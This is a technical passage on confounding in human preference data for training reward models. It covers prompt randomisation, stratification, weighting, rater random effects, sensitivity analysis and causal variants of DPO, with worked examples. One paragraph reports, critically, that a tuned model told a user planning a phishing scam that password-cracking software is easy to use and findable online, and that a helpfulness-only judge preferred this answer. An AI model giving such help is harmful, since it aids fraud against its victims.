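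When some raters lack the knowledge to judge certain prompts, a developer can randomise those prompts among only the raters who have it. For example, medical prompts can be assigned at random among doctors, so that which prompts a doctor judges doesn't depend on the doctor's age, strictness or other traits. But then no lay person judges those prompts, so the developer can't learn from the data what patients would prefer. If that matters, some lay raters need to judge medical prompts too. Their judgments of accuracy will be poor, but their views on whether an answer is understandable are still useful.

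It is harder to give annotators a personal stake in prompts they didn't choose, so it may be better to let them keep their own prompts and randomise something else. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants kept their own queries while the researchers controlled the model's access to memories. Each comparison contained one answer written with memories and one without, so a person's interests can't explain the average difference between the two for the pairs they judged. But if memories helped more on travel than on health, this could still be because different people had asked about the two subjects.

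Community Alignment uses a mixed design, in which raters respond to both their own prompts and assigned ones. This lets researchers compare many raters on the same prompts while also covering what people ask in practice. However, Zhang and colleagues report that raters always wrote the prompts themselves after the first turn. A difference between assigned and self-written prompts could therefore come from who wrote the prompt or from its position in the conversation. Randomising whether each new conversation starts with the rater's own prompt or someone else's would avoid this problem, if the analysis compares only opening turns.

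### What datasets and laboratories randomise

Public datasets tend to randomise some parts of the process but not others. PRISM randomised the models but not the prompts, while the survey that Zhang and colleagues ran alongside Community Alignment randomised the prompts but not the responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* sampled prompts by language, or by topic and complexity. This controls the mix of prompts in the dataset, but separating the effect of the topic from that of the rater would require assigning raters to prompts at random.

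Laboratories disclose less. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers have published about their methods, found no information on how Anthropic selected prompts in its work after its 2022 HH-RLHF paper.

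## Stratifying, weighting and modelling rater effects after collection

Most preference data already exist, and the people who collected them rarely assigned prompts to raters at random. An analyst can still remove some of the confounding if the records show what kind of rater gave each label and if each kind of rater saw each kind of prompt.

### Averaging within groups

The simplest method is stratification. The analyst calculates the win rate within each group of similar raters, then averages the groups according to their shares of the target population:

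$$P^*\big(L(x;y,y')=1\big) = \sum_c P^*(C=c)\;P(L=1 \mid X=x,\,Y=y,\,Y'=y',\,C=c).$$

Here $C$ is the rater's group and $P^*(C=c)$ is that group's share of the target population. Statisticians call this the adjustment formula, or standardisation. Pooling the data also averages over the groups, but it weights each group by its share of the labels on each kind of prompt, which can vary between kinds of prompt.

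In the example of experts and lay raters, experts wrote 90% of the technical prompts and 10% of the everyday ones. The detailed answer's win rate was 80% among experts and 40% among lay raters, so its pooled win rates were 76% on technical prompts and 44% on everyday ones. If experts make up half the target population, the formula gives $0.5 \times 80 + 0.5 \times 40 = 60\%$ for both types of prompt. The false effect of prompt type disappears because both types now use the same group weights.

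The groups have to capture whatever links annotators' tastes to the examples they rate. If experts who write technical prompts like detail more than experts who write everyday ones do, some confounding remains within the expert group.

### Weighting individual labels

Inverse-probability weighting gets the same answer by counting some labels more than others. Each label on a technical prompt gets the weight

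$$w = \frac{P^*(C=c)}{P(C=c \mid \text{technical})}.$$

If the target population has the same mix of groups as the pool, this weight is proportional to one divided by the probability that a rater from group $c$ judges a technical prompt, which explains the name. The calculation below assumes 1,000 labels on technical prompts and a target population that is half experts.

| | Experts | Lay raters |
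|---|---|---|
| Labels | 900 | 100 |
| Weight per label | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 |
| Weighted labels | 500 | 500 |
| Weighted wins for the detailed answer | 400 | 200 |

The detailed answer wins 600 of 1,000 weighted labels, or 60%. A developer can also multiply each pair's term in the reward model's loss by that pair's weight. The best-fitting score gap is then 0.41 on both types of prompt, instead of 1.15 on technical prompts and −0.24 on everyday ones.

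This correction costs precision, because half of the result now depends on 100 labels. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted labels would be as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{900 \times 0.56^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360.$$

The standard error of the win rate rises from about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. The true increase is probably larger, because the formula treats labels as independent. If two people had supplied all 100 lay labels, half of the estimate would depend on their tastes.

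If experts had written 99% of the technical prompts, each lay label would have a weight of 50, the effective sample size would be about 40, and one misclick by a lay rater would move the estimate by 5 points. Analysts call this weak overlap. Stratification has the same problem, but it is less obvious because no large weight appears in the calculation.

Some analysts cap the largest weights. In the original example, a cap of 2 would raise the effective sample size to about 720 but move the estimate from 60% to 69%. The cap effectively changes the share of experts in the target population from 50% to 71%.

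Describing raters in more detail can remove more confounding but make overlap worse. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) describe this trade-off for texts in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, where they estimate how one feature of a text affects its readers while holding the rest of the text constant. A more detailed description of the rest leaves out less, but some combinations of details then occur almost only with the feature or almost only without it, which leads to extreme weights. Likewise, dividing raters by age, education, country and profession may remove more confounding than dividing them by expertise alone, but some of the smaller groups may have judged only one kind of prompt.

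### When a group never saw a kind of prompt

If lay raters judged no technical prompts, how often they would choose the detailed answer on those prompts is unknown, and their weight would be infinite. An analyst can still calculate limits on the win rate for the whole population. Lay raters might choose the detailed answer anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, so if experts choose it 80% of the time, its win rate in a population of half experts lies between 40% and 90%.

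Any narrower answer needs an assumption, for example that lay raters like detail equally on technical and everyday prompts. This may be true, but the data can't confirm it. Regression software often builds in such an assumption without warning. Suppose experts judged both types of prompt and lay raters judged only everyday ones. A model with one term for the group and one for the prompt type would still produce a lay win rate for technical prompts, because it applies the same prompt-type effect to both groups. An analyst can avoid the assumption by reporting a result for experts only.

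### A parameter for each rater

Grouping raters ignores differences within each group. If the data include rater IDs, an analyst can give each rater their own parameters. A fixed-effects model estimates these from that rater's labels alone. In the example of the lenient and strict raters, pooling the ratings made a disliked feature appear to add 19 points. A fixed intercept for each rater recovers the true effect of –5, because the analysis then compares only scores from the same person.

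Leniency cancels out of comparisons, so rater slopes matter more there. Fixed-effect slopes are very unstable when each rater gave only a few labels. A rater who chose the longer answer in all five of their pairs would get an infinite slope for length.

Random effects avoid this by assuming that all raters' slopes come from one distribution, usually a normal one. The model estimates the distribution's mean $\bar b$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and moves each rater's own estimate $\hat b_i$ towards the mean:

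$$\tilde b_i = \bar b + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_i^2}\,(\hat b_i - \bar b).$$

Here $s_i$ is the standard error of the rater's own estimate. This adjustment is known as partial pooling. Movva and colleagues estimated an average slope for prose of –0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42. With those values, if a rater's own labels suggest a slope of +0.5, partial pooling reduces it to +0.04 when the estimate comes from about 20 informative pairs, but only to +0.41 when it comes from 200.

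Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, applied such a model to 12,249 comparisons of AI answers to scientific questions. Answers with one standard deviation more citations won 3.5 percentage points less often, while those with more diverse citations won 1.8 points more often. The model let these effects vary with the subject, the type of question and the two language models that wrote the answers, but not with the rater. If chemists judged most of the chemistry questions, the estimated effect of citations in chemistry would therefore mix the effect of the subject with the chemists' own taste.

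A random-effects model can misestimate the average rater's slope when raters' slopes are related to how many informative pairs they judge. Suppose half of the raters have a slope of 0.8 for long answers and judge 40 informative pairs each, while the other half have a slope of 0 and judge four each. The average rater has a slope of 0.4, but pooling all the labels gives about 0.73. A random-effects model gives about 0.65, even if it has the correct standard deviation, because it gives more weight to raters whose slopes it can estimate precisely, and here those are the raters who like long answers. Collecting ten times as many labels from each rater would bring the estimate down to 0.48, but adding more raters of the same two kinds would not help.

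In the earlier example of ten raters, where one prolific rater reversed the overall result, every rater had judged at least 100 pairs. A random-effects model would estimate an average slope of about 0.36, close to the true 0.4 and far from the pooled –0.2. When raters have few labels, an analyst can let the average slope depend on how many pairs each rater judged, or can estimate each rater's slope separately and average the slopes with equal weights, which adds noise.

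These models also assume a shape for the relationship between features and preferences. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that a linear model can reverse the apparent importance of two criteria if the true relationship is not linear and the sample is unbalanced. Their method assumes only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall score. They used it to estimate how reviewers for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as a group turned scores for contribution, soundness and presentation into an overall rating. Replacing each reviewer's own weighting with the group's would have changed nearly 16% of decisions, under a simplified model of how the conference decides. But a reviewer's rating can differ from the group's formula because of a strength or flaw that the three scores missed, and this adjustment would remove that information too.

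### Rater terms in a clinical dataset

MENTAT, a set of questions about psychiatric practice, shows how rater terms affect a real preference model. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) asked eight clinicians to judge 57 questions that could have several reasonable answers, such as whether to admit a patient. For each question, a clinician scored five answers from 0 to 100. The clinicians completed 657 questionnaires, about 11.5 per question, so some must have judged the same question more than once.

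The researchers turned the scores into comparisons, with the higher-scoring answer as the winner and ties left out. They then fitted a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid \text{rater } a) = \sigma\big(\gamma_a + \alpha_a(\beta_i - \beta_j)\big).$$

The answers' scores $\beta$ are the same for all raters, but each rater has an offset $\gamma_a$ and a slope $\alpha_a$, which measures how sharply the rater separates good answers from bad ones. If two answers' scores differ by 1, a rater with a slope of 2 chooses the better answer 88% of the time, and a rater with a slope of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. The slope doesn't measure taste for a particular feature, so the model cannot represent a clinician who favours hospital admission more than the others do.

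The offset is harder to interpret. With an offset of 1, the model gives each of two equally good answers a 73% chance of beating the other, which is impossible unless the order of the pair means something, such as left and right on a screen. All eight fitted offsets were positive, which Lamparth and colleagues take as a sign that clinicians tend to favour one answer over all the others. Positive offsets would also appear if the data listed the winner of each pair first.

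To limit the rater terms, the researchers added a penalty

$$\lambda_0 \lVert\gamma_a\rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert 1-\alpha_a\rVert^2,$$

which pulls the offsets towards 0 and the slopes towards 1, where the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. This is a form of partial pooling. They also kept offsets between –3 and 3 and slopes between 0.5 and 2, though removing these bounds made no significant difference.

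Because the final labels use only the answers' scores, they describe a hypothetical rater with an offset of 0 and a slope of 1, not the average of the eight clinicians. For two answers whose scores differ by 2, this rater would pick the better one 88% of the time, whereas an equal mix of raters with slopes of 0.5 and 2 would pick it 86% of the time. The published probabilities also don't reflect uncertainty in the fitted scores.

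The researchers checked where each model ranked the answer that the question's author considered best. The hierarchical model always ranked it in the top three, while the ordinary model ranked it last at least once. They acknowledge that the test is not ideal. Some of the clinicians who wrote questions also rated answers, and an author's favourite may not be the answer psychiatrists generally prefer. Because the questions came in random order, the rater terms here mainly reduce noise, and the result is little evidence of how well such terms would correct data in which raters chose their own questions.

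### Causal preference optimisation

The methods so far reweight raters. Lin and colleagues reweight texts, in a method called causal preference optimisation (CPO) for tuning a language model on ratings of single texts. It estimates the average rating that the target population would give to the texts a language model writes:

$$\text{expected rating} \approx \text{average of } w_t\,r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{m(t)}{s(t)}.$$

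Here $r_t$ is the rating of a text $t$, and the average is over all rated texts in the dataset. The weight $w_t$ is $m(t)/s(t)$, where $m(t)$ is the probability that the language model would write the text and $s(t)$ is the probability of showing it to a rater. Suppose a platform shows texts A and B equally often, and raters give them 60 and 40 on average. If the language model writes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, A's ratings get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and B's get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the expected rating is 56. Training then adjusts the language model to increase the expected rating.

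CPO assumes that texts are assigned to raters at random, with known probabilities, and that the language model writes only texts that could have appeared in the dataset. Under those conditions, no rater characteristic, measured or not, confounds the results, because none affects which texts a rater sees. The weights adjust for the difference between the texts people rated and the texts the language model writes, but they don't remove confounding.

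A doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds a model $\hat g$ that predicts the rating of any text. DR-CPO averages these predictions over texts the language model writes, then corrects the average using the weighted prediction errors on the randomised data. The result is right on average if either the assignment probabilities or the predictions are right.

The same idea works for rater groups. Suppose an analyst correctly predicts that experts choose the detailed answer to technical prompts 80% of the time, but predicts 70% for lay raters when the true figure is 40%. In a population of half experts, the predicted win rate is 75%. The lay raters' labels fall 30 points below the prediction, and with correct weights they count for half, so the correction is –15 points and the result is 60%. If the analyst had correctly predicted 40% for lay raters, the correction would have been zero even with wrong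 weights.

Double robustness doesn't protect against a confounder that both parts of the estimator leave out. Without random assignment, DR-CPO needs a prediction model that accounts for every confounder, and Lin and colleagues concede that analysts rarely know the full set. A model trained on confounded ratings can predict those ratings well and still be wrong about what a random rater would choose.

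In one experiment, the prediction model learned from ratings with their signs reversed, so that texts people liked counted as disliked. Tuning on its predictions alone made the language model significantly worse. DR-CPO improved somewhat, which the researchers could not explain. DR-CPO also had the correct ratings from a randomised experiment, so the result shows that randomised data can correct a very bad prediction model. It does not show that the method works on a dataset with no random assignment. GPT-4 judged the outputs, and its agreement with human judges was low (0.22, where 0 is chance), though people agreed with one another even less (0.17). Lin and colleagues leave the extension to paired responses for future work.

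### What to adjust for

Adding rater variables to an analysis can make it worse. As a general rule, *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) recommends blocking every path that creates a misleading association and leaving alone the paths that carry the effect.

Adjusting for a variable can remove confounding even if that variable is not the confounder. Suppose a vendor sends experts to one queue and lay raters to another, each with its own mix of prompts, and assigns prompts at random within each queue. Adjusting for the queue removes the confounding even if nobody recorded expertise, because expertise affects exposure only through the queue. But the analyst would still need to know who the experts are to describe a population with a different share of experts.

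Demographics are usually proxies for the traits that affect preferences, and adjusting for a proxy can leave most of the confounding in place. Suppose the records show whether raters have a technical degree but not whether they are experts, and that 80% of experts but only 20% of lay raters have one. After adjusting for degrees, the detailed answer appears to win 73% of comparisons on technical prompts and 47% on everyday ones. The false gap has shrunk only from 32 points to 27. Even if the figures were 95% and 5%, a gap of 13 points would remain. Most people without a degree who write technical prompts are still experts, so prompt type still predicts expertise within each degree group.

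The time an annotator spends on a comparison can depend on the responses as well as on the annotator's care. If a detailed answer wins because people read it more closely, adjusting for reading time removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

Adjusting for the time spent on each judgment can also create a spurious association. Suppose patient raters choose the detailed answer 70% of the time and hurried raters 50%, whether the answers are long or short. Patient raters always take more than a minute, while hurried raters do so only when the answers are long. With equal numbers of both kinds of rater and random assignment, raters choose the detailed answer in 60% of comparisons for long and short answers alike. An analyst who keeps only the judgments that took over a minute will find 60% for long answers and 70% for short ones, because only patient raters remain in the short-answer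 group.

Agreement with the majority is worse, since it depends directly on the label. If three raters judge every pair and each chooses the detailed answer 60% of the time, keeping only the labels that match the majority raises the detailed answer's win rate to 66%. This filter exaggerates every preference, even when no rater was careless. A safer measure of speed or care comes from practice items that all raters completed before the main task. Unlike a rater's speed on the pairs being analysed, this measure cannot be affected by those pairs.

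Adjusting for a variable can introduce bias even if the variable was fixed in advance. Suppose raters join a specialist team either because they like coding, which affects the prompts they choose, or because they are strict, which affects their labels. The two traits may be unrelated among all raters, but within the team, a rater who doesn't like coding is probably strict. Adjusting for team membership would therefore create an association between the prompts raters choose and how strictly they label.

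Variables that affect exposure but not preference, such as a time zone that determines a rater's batch, are also poor choices for adjustment. Adjusting for them reduces precision and, in a linear model, amplifies any confounding that remains. If time zone explained half of the variation in exposure, adjusting for it would double the remaining bias. Adjusting for a variable that affects preference but not exposure is usually harmless and can make the estimate more precise.

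### How strong an unmeasured factor would have to be

Analysts cannot prove that they have measured every confounder, but they can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unmeasured one would have to be to overturn the result.

Suppose nobody had recorded expertise, and the analyst sees only that the detailed answer wins 32 points more often on technical prompts. A hidden trait that some raters have and others lack would produce a false difference of

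$$(\text{gap in the trait's share between prompt types}) \times (\text{gap in win rates between raters with and without it}).$$

This assumes that the trait affects choices equally on both types of prompt. The table shows which combinations would explain all 32 points.

| Gap in the trait's share | Gap in win rates needed |
|---|---|
| 80 points | 40 points |
| 60 points | 53 points |
| 40 points | 80 points |
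| Under 32 points | Impossible |

Expertise matches the first row. Someone who knows how the project recruited raters can judge whether such a trait is plausible. An 80-point gap may be plausible when raters write their own prompts, but not when a vendor assigns prompts almost at random.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, extend this reasoning to regression, where the hidden factor can be of any kind. Let $B$ be the share of the variation in prompt type that the factor explains, and $A$ the share it explains of the variation in choices that prompt type leaves over. If prompt type alone explains a share $R^2$ of the variation in choices, the factor can reduce its effect to zero when

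$$\frac{A\,B}{1-B} \;\geq\; \frac{R^2}{1-R^2}.$$

In the example, $R^2$ is 10.7% and the right-hand side is 0.119. The robustness value is the strength needed when $A$ and $B$ are equal, which is 29% here. The free software package *sensemakr* does this kind of analysis.

Expertise removes the whole effect even though it explains only 6.7% of the remaining variation in choices, because it explains 64% of the variation in prompt type. A robustness value of 29% can therefore mislead an analyst who considers only that few rater traits explain that much of anyone's choices. When raters write their own prompts, an analyst should consider $A$ and $B$ separately.

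Analysts often judge whether a hidden factor, such as expertise, is plausible by comparing it with one they measured, such as education. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that several older methods of making this comparison can give wrong conclusions when the two factors are correlated, as education and expertise surely are.

Weak overlap makes results less precise and more sensitive to omitted factors. In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, the largest possible bias from an omitted factor grows with the average squared weight, the same quantity that reduced 1,000 labels to an effective 360. Lin and colleagues apply this bound to omitted features of the text and assume that readers saw texts at random.

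### When rater identifiers are missing

Many public datasets don't record who gave each label. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between two responses reveal the win rate and very little else. A 50% win rate could mean that every rater wavers, that two equal camps firmly disagree, or that nobody has a preference and the interface forced a choice. The data would be identical in all three cases, although a developer might average the labels in the first, personalise the model in the second and ask a clearer question in the third.

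Two changes to data collection help separate these cases. Repeated judgments by the same rater show how much of the disagreement persists, and a "no preference" button shows how many people would rather not choose. Collecting both for a small part of the dataset may be enough. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, up to 64 labels of each kind per question, alongside 512 ordinary ones, were enough to reliably identify the right response to disagreement, while ordinary labels alone did little better than guessing. However, the three simulated cases were quite distinct, and less distinct cases would need many more labels.

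Offering raters three responses instead of two also helps. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that one choice between two responses per person can't reveal how tastes are distributed, however many people take part. Suppose half the raters have a slope of 3 for length and the other half a slope of –3. Every comparison between two lengths comes out at 50%, just as it would if nobody cared about length. Offered a short, a medium and a long answer, these raters would choose the medium one only 5% of the time, while indifferent raters would choose it a third of the time. The general result assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the responses vary enough.

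Other information about raters or their labels can sometimes substitute for rater identifiers. Dumoulin and colleagues recovered the separate preferences of two simulated raters from anonymous comparisons, but only after telling the model that there were two raters and how each one made choices. Analysts rarely know either in practice. Shirali and colleagues need to know only which pairs of labels came from the same person. They use these pairs to estimate how much preferences vary between raters and to partly correct the distortion caused by averaging those preferences. They prove that no standard estimator can reliably measure this variation from fully anonymous data. A vendor could link labels from the same person by replacing names with random codes.

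These methods describe how tastes vary but don't by themselves remove confounding. Chidambaram and colleagues also offer an algorithm that sorts raters into hidden types, but it assumes that every type is equally likely to see any prompt, which isn't true if raters wrote their own prompts. Guessing a rater's type from the prompt doesn't solve the problem either, because if an analyst labels everyone who wrote a technical prompt an expert, there are no lay raters on technical prompts to compare them with.

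The most direct remedy is to collect a small new sample. A developer could take 100 technical prompts from the anonymous dataset, show each prompt's original pair of answers to a different randomly chosen rater, and compare the results with the original labels. The new win rate would have a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough to distinguish the 76% in the confounded data from the 60% that randomly chosen raters would give, provided that the new raters come from the target population.

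## Training reward models that take the rater into account

If the records show who gave each label, or what standard that person applied, a developer can give this information to the reward model during training. The model can then learn different preferences for different raters. How much confounding this removes depends mainly on whether different raters judged similar prompts.

### One dataset, two objectives

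Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the idea on HH-RLHF, whose raters judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, each on their own type of prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added artificial labels for the missing combinations, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could control how often a rater's objective $C$ matched the type of prompt:

$$\rho = P(\text{type}(X) = C).$$

The objective and the prompt type always match at $\rho = 1$, as in the original data, and are unrelated at $\rho = 0.5$, as under random assignment. Each of the six training sets had 30,000 comparisons, split equally between the two objectives. The reward models received the objective but not the prompt type, and predicted labels for comparisons outside their training data.

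All three reward models started from the same numerical summary of a prompt and response, produced by the language model Llama-3-8B. The base model fed this summary and the objective into a single network, which output a score. In the multihead model, a shared network first turned the summary into 512 numbers, $\hat z$, without using the objective. Each of the two objectives had its own smaller network, or head, which turned $\hat z$ into a score. Each label trained the shared network and the head for that rater's objective, but not the other head.

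The shared network can still mix up the prompt and the rater. If harmlessness raters mostly see provocative prompts, their head may learn to treat a provocative prompt as a reason for their choices. The adversarial model therefore added a classifier that tries to guess the rater's objective from $\hat z$. If the classifier succeeds, $\hat z$ probably still contains the prompt type. The two sides have opposing goals. The classifier tries to make its own prediction loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, as small as possible. The shared network and the heads try to predict the raters' choices well while keeping the classifier's loss large, so together they minimise

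$$\mathcal{L}_R - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

Each training step works like this:

1. The shared network computes $\hat z$ for both responses, and the head for the rater's objective scores them. The usual Bradley–Terry loss on these scores is $\mathcal{L}_R$.
2. The classifier guesses the objective from each $\hat z$, which gives $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$.
3. The classifier changes its parameters to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$.
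4. The heads change theirs to reduce $\mathcal{L}_R$. The shared network also reduces $\mathcal{L}_R$, but at the same time it tries to increase $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$.

The constant $\lambda$, which was 1 here, sets how strongly the shared network is trained to defeat the classifier. At $\rho = 0.9$, a classifier that can identify the prompt type perfectly has a loss of 0.33, and one that has to guess has a loss of 0.69. The shared network can raise the loss from 0.33 to 0.69 by dropping the prompt type from $\hat z$. At $\rho = 0.5$, the prompt type is uninformative about the objective, so the loss is 0.69 whether or not the classifier can identify it.

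The table gives the percentage of labels that each reward model predicted correctly. In mismatched cases, the rater applied one objective to the other objective's type of prompt.

| $\rho$ in training | Mismatched: base | Multihead | Adversarial | Matched: base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 0.6 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 61.3 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
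| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| 0.8 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

At $\rho = 1$, every model fell below 55% on mismatched cases, and the adversarial model did worst. The helpfulness head was trained without any labels on provocative prompts, so its scores on those prompts were guesses regardless of the architecture.

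At $\rho = 0.9$, only about 3,000 of the 30,000 training comparisons were mismatched, but the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched cases rose by 5.4 points. The multihead model needed about 6,000 mismatched comparisons to do as well. Part of the adversarial model's advantage is probably unrelated to confounding, because it also led by 0.8 points at $\rho = 0.5$, where there was no confounding.

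On matched cases, the adversarial model did best after training on the most confounded data (68.4%) and worst after training on randomised data (66.3%). A developer who tested only on matched cases would wrongly conclude that confounded data is better for training.

Real data rarely include users' objectives, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices or inferring their objectives from demographics and past interactions.

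### Causal Direct Preference Optimization

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, object that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar rely mainly on changing the data and offer no scalable correction. Their own method, CDPO, is meant to correct data that already exist. It extends Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), in which the language model serves as its own reward model. A response's score is

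$$r_\theta(x,y) = \kappa \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before training, and $\kappa$ is a constant. A response scores highly if training has made it more likely. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry loss.

CDPO assumes a causal graph in which a context $U$ affects both the prompt and the label. The prompt affects the responses, and the responses affect the label. For HH-RLHF, $U$ is the rater's objective. For SHP, the dataset of Reddit votes, $U$ is one of 18 communities, and it also affects the responses directly because members write them. The aim is to apply the adjustment formula, which averages over contexts with the same weights for every prompt. The loss is

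$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^w,y^\ell)}\;\mathbb{E}_{u\sim p(u)}\,\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,u,y^w) - r_\theta(x,u,y^\ell)\big).$$

For each batch of comparisons, the algorithm draws several contexts from the list, inserts each one into the prompts as text, and computes the scores. It then averages the losses over the contexts and updates the language model. Le and colleagues used both objectives as contexts for HH-RLHF and four communities at a time for SHP.

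They compared CDPO with DPO and with β-DPO, a variant that adapts the constant $\kappa$ to each batch. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response scores higher. The win rate is how often another language model picks the trained model's response over the preferred response in the dataset.

| | Accuracy: DPO | CDPO | Win rate: DPO | β-DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
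| SHP, 0.5 billion parameters | 58.6% | 64.5% | 52.7% | 53.0% | 54.5% |
| SHP, 1.1 billion | 60.5% | 63.7% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| SHP, 3 billion | 58.6% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 53.7% | 55.5% |
| HH-RLHF, 0.5 billion | 57.4% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| HH-RLHF, 1.1 billion | 58.2% | 60.2% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 56.8% |
| HH-RLHF, 3 billion | 60.2% | 62.9% | 58.2% | 59.9% | 57.5% |

CDPO had the highest accuracy in every row and also beat β-DPO each time. But every accuracy is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that the test sets held only 256 pairs. If so, the smallest model gained two correct pairs on HH-RLHF, from 147 to 149, and 15 on SHP. The 3-billion-parameter model's win rate on HH-RLHF was below both baselines, although a different judge put it slightly above them.

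The judge was asked only which response was more helpful, even on prompts from the harmlessness data. In one published example, a user planning a phishing scam asks whether password-cracking software is easy to use. The judge preferred CDPO's answer, which was that the software is easy to use and the user can find it on the internet. These win rates are therefore poor evidence of how well CDPO learned the harmlessness standard.

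### Judgments that nobody made

The held-out data have the same confounding as the training data, so higher accuracy on them doesn't show that CDPO removed any. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment, removing confounding from the training data lowered accuracy on matched cases and raised it on mismatched ones. Le and colleagues tested only on pairs with their original labels, and in HH-RLHF all of those pairs are matched.

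CDPO's loss also doesn't match the adjustment formula. The formula needs the win rate among raters in each context, but CDPO attaches contexts to a comparison regardless of who judged it, and keeps the recorded winner each time. In the example of experts and lay raters, the detailed answer wins 76% of the pooled comparisons on technical prompts. CDPO would add "expert" to one copy of each comparison and "lay rater" to another, so the detailed answer would win 76% of the comparisons under both tags, and the best-fitting score gap would still be 1.15. Stratification would give 60%, because it calculates the win rate within each group before averaging.

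A developer could fix this by training with each label's real context and averaging over contexts only when predicting. The multihead model is already trained this way, so the developer would only need to average the predictions of its two heads.

Even the corrected procedure would fail on HH-RLHF as collected, because the data lack overlap. No helpfulness rater judged a provocative prompt, so the helpfulness head can only extrapolate to such prompts. The lack of overlap is less extreme in SHP, where each question belongs to one community but communities with related subjects probably get some similar questions.

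CDPO's gains in accuracy may have another cause, such as the varied text in the prompts making a small model less sensitive to incidental wording. Replacing the real contexts with meaningless tags would test this. To test whether CDPO reduces confounding, a researcher could train a model with CDPO on Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's data at $\rho = 0.9$ and measure its accuracy on mismatched cases.

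### Linking labels from the same person

Rater identifiers can help even if nobody recorded the raters' objectives. If one person judged both technical and everyday prompts and chose the detailed answer equally often on both, the type of prompt probably didn't affect their choice. This comparison is impossible with anonymous labels. *PRISM-X* notes that HH-RLHF and Arena lack stable user identifiers or detailed information about users.

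Rater identifiers also help to estimate how responses rank by average reward. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons cannot establish this ranking when there are two or more types of rater and the probability of a choice changes continuously with the difference in rewards. Replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with a similar one therefore doesn't help.

In *The Sign Estimator*, El Gadarri, Aouad and Farias (2025) recover the correct ranking without modelling individual raters, under assumptions they call mild. Their method replaces the usual loss with one for binary classification. For a single pair, the simplest such loss counts wrong predictions, so the best prediction is whichever response the majority chose. The assumptions must therefore rule out pools in which the majority and the average disagree. In an earlier example, 30% of raters had log-odds of 4 in favour of a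 response and 70% had –1, so the average favoured the response but the majority didn't. Nobody can tell from anonymous data whether a pool is like this.

Shirali and colleagues instead use pairs of labels from the same person. They train a model to predict the probability that one rater makes two given choices, which can concern two different comparisons. They then apply it to the same comparison twice. Let $J_1$ be the probability that a random rater would choose response $y$ both times, and $J_2$ the probability that they would choose $y$ and then $y'$. If $p_u$ is the probability that a rater of type $u$ chooses $y$, then

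$$J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2 = \mathbb{E}[p_u^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}[p_u]\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(p_u).$$

Dividing this by $\sigma'(\bar z)^2$ gives an approximate variance of the log-odds, $V$. We can put $V$ into the earlier approximation for the pooled win rate, $\sigma(\bar z) + \tfrac12\sigma''(\bar z)V$, and train the model to produce the average log-odds $\bar z$ that make this formula match the labels.

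In the earlier pool, half the raters have log-odds of 3 and half have 1. A random rater would choose the response twice with probability 72.1%, and the pooled win rate is 84.2%, so the variance of $p_u$ is 0.012. The correction raises the estimated log-odds from 1.67 to about 2.1, compared with a true average of 2.

The correction is much less useful when raters differ sharply. In the pool with log-odds of 4 and –1, it moves the pooled value from –0.07 to –0.12, farther from the true average of +0.5.

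### When every type of rater judges every pair

A developer who has a label from every type of rater on every pair can recover the average exactly, using only the pairs on which all types agree. In the half-and-half pool, both types choose the response with probability $0.953 \times 0.731 = 69.6\%$, and both choose the other one with probability 1.3%. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, before rounding, is 4. Dividing by the number of types gives 2, the true average.

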